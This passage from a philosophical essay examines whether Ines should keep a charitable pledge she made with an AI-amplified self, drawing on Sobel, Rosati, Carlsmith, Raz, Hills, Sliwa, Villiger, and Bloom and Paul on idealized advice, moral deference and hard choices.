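But someone who is only partly informed can give worse advice than someone who knows less. If Lonnie learns that he is dehydrated but not that the tap water is contaminated, his new knowledge leads him to drink it. Similarly, the amplified Ines had read about worms and wages but had never lived on four-fifths of her income.

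It also isn't obvious why a theory that bases a person's good on her desires should correct those desires first. David Enoch presses this objection by comparing desires to a watch. Changing a watch's battery to keep it accurate makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good, there seems to be no error for better information to correct.

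Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that a person needs information so that her desire responds to what the option is really like. He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester clears her palate between flavours and varies the order, so that she doesn't judge the first one by the taste of toothpaste. She can do this without having a particular answer in mind.

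On Sobel's account, the amplified self deserves extra weight only where the AI gave her a more accurate picture of the options. Suppose the AI described a sick child's life in detail but covered her own family's security in one line of a budget. She would have more information than before, but the comparison would be unfair, like comparing two ice creams when one was served melted.

### Could a fully informed self exist?

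Fifteen years before that defence, Sobel had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach was unworkable. The adviser would have to know what it is like to live each possible life. If she lived them one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Someone who remembers being a film star can't find out what it is like to spend a whole life in a remote village and know of nothing else. If the adviser instead forgot each life before starting the next, she would have separate verdicts and no obvious way to combine them. She might also find the actual person's life so limited by comparison that she wished that person dead.

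Connie Rosati raised further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The adviser may care about things that don't matter to the actual person. For example, an adviser would need empathy to understand how much a man hurts his friends by listing their faults. If the man has no empathy, he may be unmoved by what the adviser wants for him, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Appreciating each life takes a certain sort of character, and someone who could adopt both characters might have none of her own from which to prefer either life.

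Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests avoiding the problem by requiring the adviser to know only what the actual person is capable of knowing. Sarch (2010) rejects the assumption behind the chocolate example, that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Rosati also objected that these theories tie a person to her present motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) answers that a person's ideals are among those motives.

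Doubts about whether such an adviser could exist don't apply to the amplified Ines, who did exist and needed only to read some studies and think for three days. But her knowledge was limited, so what she wanted for Ines is at most evidence of what is good for Ines.

Rosati's worry about caring does apply to Ines. She still cares about sick children, so advice based on their future earnings appeals to something that matters to her. If the new ranking has faded, advice based on putting strangers before her family may not appeal to anything she cares about. If Sarch is right, that advice could still be good, but she would be following it without seeing in it anything that mattered to her.

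### Ideal selves who disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even if fully informed selves are possible, a person may have many of them, and they may want different things. What she ends up valuing may depend on the order in which she reads books, meets people and has new experiences. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false claims or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. It is unclear whether his ideal self should have read the book, because a self who hasn't read it lacks some information, but reading it looks like brainwashing to him now.

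He could choose the procedure that best fits his present values, but those values may conflict with each other, and he hoped the procedure would correct them. Asking his ideal self to choose is circular, because he doesn't yet know which self that is. If the resulting self approved of the procedure, that approval wouldn't independently support it, because the procedure produced that self.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with something Carlsmith can't understand. This self tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this self has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong, and he doubts that there has to be an answer. He thinks people ultimately have to decide for themselves how much authority to give their hypothetical selves.

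Smith is more hopeful, and holds that fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given situation. Carlsmith allows that ideal selves might converge but doesn't count on it. He also points out that partial agreement could be useful. Suppose Ines repeated the weekend three times, taking up the arguments in a different order each time, and decided to give a twentieth of her income, then a tenth, then a fifth. She would have no reason to call any one of these the informed answer, but all three support giving at least a twentieth. If she decided after a fourth weekend to give nothing, the results would no longer agree even on that minimum.

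### Raz's test for authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, writing mainly about governments, argued that one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's directives than by working out what to do herself. The authority therefore doesn't have to be an ideal adviser and can make mistakes, as long as she would make worse ones alone. Raz later made explicit that getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding it for oneself.

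If someone passes the test, Raz thinks his directive should replace the reasons it was based on, because adding it to them would count those reasons twice. This would suit Ines, who can no longer weigh the reasons herself. She could still reject a clear mistake, which Raz distinguishes from a large one. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though it may be out by very little. Another total could be out by thousands without anyone noticing unless they did the sum again. If the pledge letter gave a fifth of Ines's 4,000 a month as 8,000, she could see the error without the AI's help.

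Authority on this view also varies with the subject and the person. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may have no reason to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. Ines is a pharmacist and can probably judge for herself whether the tablets get rid of worms, but she is much less able to judge statistics about adult earnings. If the AI was reliable, she would probably do better to follow her amplified self's choice of charity than to choose again unaided.

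How much she should give, however, depends partly on her family's needs, which will change and which she knows as well without the AI. Following the pledge might be the best way to act on her reasons this year but a bad way if her brother later falls ill. The amplified self would then lose its authority over the amount, because it gave its directive once and can't revise it.

Ines can't use the test to choose between her two rankings of values. The test is whether she would comply better with the reasons she already has. By giving away a fifth of her income, she complies better if strangers come first and worse if her family does. She would have to know which ranking was right before she could tell whether the amplified self had authority, and that is what she wanted the amplified self to tell her. Raz believed that reasons apply to people whatever they think, so she may well be wrong about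 which ones she has, but his view doesn't help her find out.

It also seems that people should decide for themselves whom to put first, just as they should decide whom to marry. The amplified Ines could answer that Ines did decide for herself, over three days. That reply is fair if she worked out the ranking herself, but not if she took the AI's word for it.

### Taking a past self's word on a moral question

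People take a stranger's word for the time of the next train, but it seems odd to take someone's word that an action is wrong. In a 2009 article, the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend whose judgement she trusts, and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that she lacks understanding, which includes being able to explain the reasons in one's own words and apply them to new cases. Eleanor couldn't say, for example, whether it is also wrong to eat oysters. Hills thinks that acting well means acting for the reasons that make an action right, and Eleanor doesn't know what they are. In Hills's view, Eleanor should treat the friend's opinion as advice, and accept or reject it on its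 merits.

Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that relying on other people's moral judgement is no worse than relying on their word about anything else. People do it often and sensibly. For example, a daughter deciding whether to move her father into a nursing home may know she is too tired to judge fairly and ask a wise friend what she ought to do. Sliwa thinks that where such reliance seems wrong, something else explains it, such as the person's failure to see an answer she should have been able to see herself. Someone who asks for advice because she wants to do the right thing can also deserve credit when she does the right thing.

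The dispute applies to Ines only if her past self counts as another person. On Hedden's time-slice view it does, at least as a source of evidence. Hills should largely agree, because understanding is an ability and people can lose abilities. But Ines, unlike Eleanor, did think the question through. If she could have explained the pledge on the third evening, she signed it with understanding, whatever she has forgotten since. Her monthly payments are more like Eleanor's refusal to eat bacon. When her brother falls ill, she will be as unable to work out what to do as Eleanor is with the oysters.

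Sliwa's argument also has some force here. Ines would keep a fifth of her income by dropping the pledge, so, like the daughter, she has good reason to distrust her own judgement and rely on someone else's. But the daughter knows how her friend has judged such things before, and can ask what would change the friend's mind. The amplified self has no record of moral judgements and can't answer questions. Ines would do better to treat its ranking as advice to think over, as Hills recommends, and also ask a living friend about the money.

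Lang's adviser avoids part of this dispute because it would tell a user only what she would tell herself if she were closer to her own ideal, never what is right. Lang therefore accepts that nobody should trust the adviser's moral conclusions unless there are independent grounds for trusting the values it started from.

### When neither option is better

Perhaps no argument could have settled which ranking Ines should choose. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) examines how far AI can help with three kinds of choice. He assumes a rational user and an unbiased AI, so the limits he finds don't come from faulty technology. In an easy choice, each option is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the others, and AI can help people find the best one faster and more accurately. For example, someone about to try shellfish for the first time could learn from an AI that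 about 3% of people are allergic to it.

In a hard choice, the best options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par". Neither is better, but they aren't equally good, because they are good in such different ways. Villiger's example is choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for doctors would settle the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. Chang thinks a person can respond by committing to some feature of one option, such as taking responsibility for other people's health. Putting her will behind that feature gives her a new reason to choose the option. A person can also drift, which means taking an option without committing to anything about it.

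An AI can help someone commit by getting her to think, or by writing a sentence that she recognises as her reason and adopts. But if she asks which career is better for her and just accepts the answer, Villiger says her choice isn't based on a reason. That seems too strong when the AI has a good record, which is a reason to believe its answer. Hard choices, though, have no correct answer, so an AI can't have a good record on them.

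If strangers' welfare and her family's security are on a par, Ines's pledge was a commitment rather than a conclusion drawn from an argument. Forgetting the argument would then matter less, because the argument couldn't have settled the question. She would only need to remember what she had committed to, perhaps being someone who doesn't ignore distant suffering, and could then decide whether to renew it.

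But Ines remembers the argument as decisive, and Villiger describes how an AI could wrongly give that impression. Someone who commits to tennis over football will choose tennis next time too, just as if she had always preferred it. An AI that learns from people's behaviour can't easily distinguish such a commitment from a preference, so it may present a hard choice as an easy one. If it told Ines that the gift was plainly better when the options were on a par, it hid from her that the choice was still hers to make. She can check the transcript for any mention that the options might be on a par.

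### Predicting what someone will come to value

Villiger's remaining category is the transformative choice, as in Paul's example of being offered the chance to become a vampire. He considers whether an AI could predict how much the person choosing would value such an option. Some bioethicists have proposed a system that would read an incapacitated patient's emails and social media posts, compare her with similar patients, and predict which treatment she would want. A similar system might predict how much someone would value being a parent.

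Villiger objects that the system would base its prediction either on how much similar people valued parenthood, which reflects their values and not hers, or on her own values about other things. It could notice, for example, that she usually enjoys things she has written about warmly, but that pattern comes from holidays and jobs, not from children. Even a perfect forecast of how she would change wouldn't settle how much weight to give her present preferences against her future ones, because that isn't a factual question. He concludes that if the values of the options don't already determine the rational choice, AI doesn't change that.

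His point about weighing present and future preferences is convincing. The objection about whose values the prediction uses is weaker, for the reason Harman gave in reply to Paul. If a system accurately predicted how much new parents would value their lives, it would be odd to ignore its predictions because they were based on other parents. Villiger also raises a more practical question, whether anyone has the data, since one person may say "rather liked" where another would say "liked".

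Most of what Ines pledged isn't transformative. Many people have taken a pay cut of a fifth, and she can ask them about it. Her new ranking is closer to a transformative change. Before the weekend, an AI could at best have predicted that she would be glad to put strangers first. That prediction wouldn't have shown that she should become someone who does.

### Why impersonal decisions feel wrong

Ines may feel uneasy about paying even if she thinks her amplified self judged better. *Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) begins with a joke about this kind of unease. A behavioural economist is agonising over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she studies decisions for a living and tells her to list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up. She yells back, "For God's sake, this is serious!"

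Bloom and Paul suggest that people want both autonomy and a kind of authenticity in a serious decision. Autonomy means making the decision oneself. Authenticity means choosing with a real grasp of what each life would be like, usually gained by imagining oneself in it. If an AI picks the economist's job and declines the other offer for her, she has neither. If it gives her a score for each job and she chooses between them, she has autonomy but not authenticity.

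Bloom thinks people would be comfortable with that second arrangement if they trusted the data. Paul doubts it, because scores leave out what the lives are like. She also points out that a new career changes what a person wants. A dentist might rate her happiness at +4 and a pianist hers at +2, yet each would be glad not to have become the other. Someone who follows the higher score may end up satisfied only because the job has replaced her old preferences. Bloom and Paul agree that it would take experiments to find out what people want from such decisions. They cite studies in which people were happy to toss a coin to choose between the opera and the theatre, but not to decide whose life to save. These studies don't settle their disagreement, because a coin toss offers neither autonomy nor authenticity.

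Whoever is right, discomfort is poor evidence that a decision was mistaken. Bloom and Paul note that if a website chose better books for someone than she did, insisting on choosing her own would only leave her with worse books. Ines may be uneasy about the pledge because it no longer feels like her decision, not because she doubts the argument.

She did make the decision herself, so she mainly lacks a grasp of the life she was choosing. She could get some of that without the AI by living on four-fifths of her income and putting the rest aside until the first payment is due in about three weeks. Three weeks won't show her what forty years would be like, but she would learn something her amplified self didn't know when she signed.
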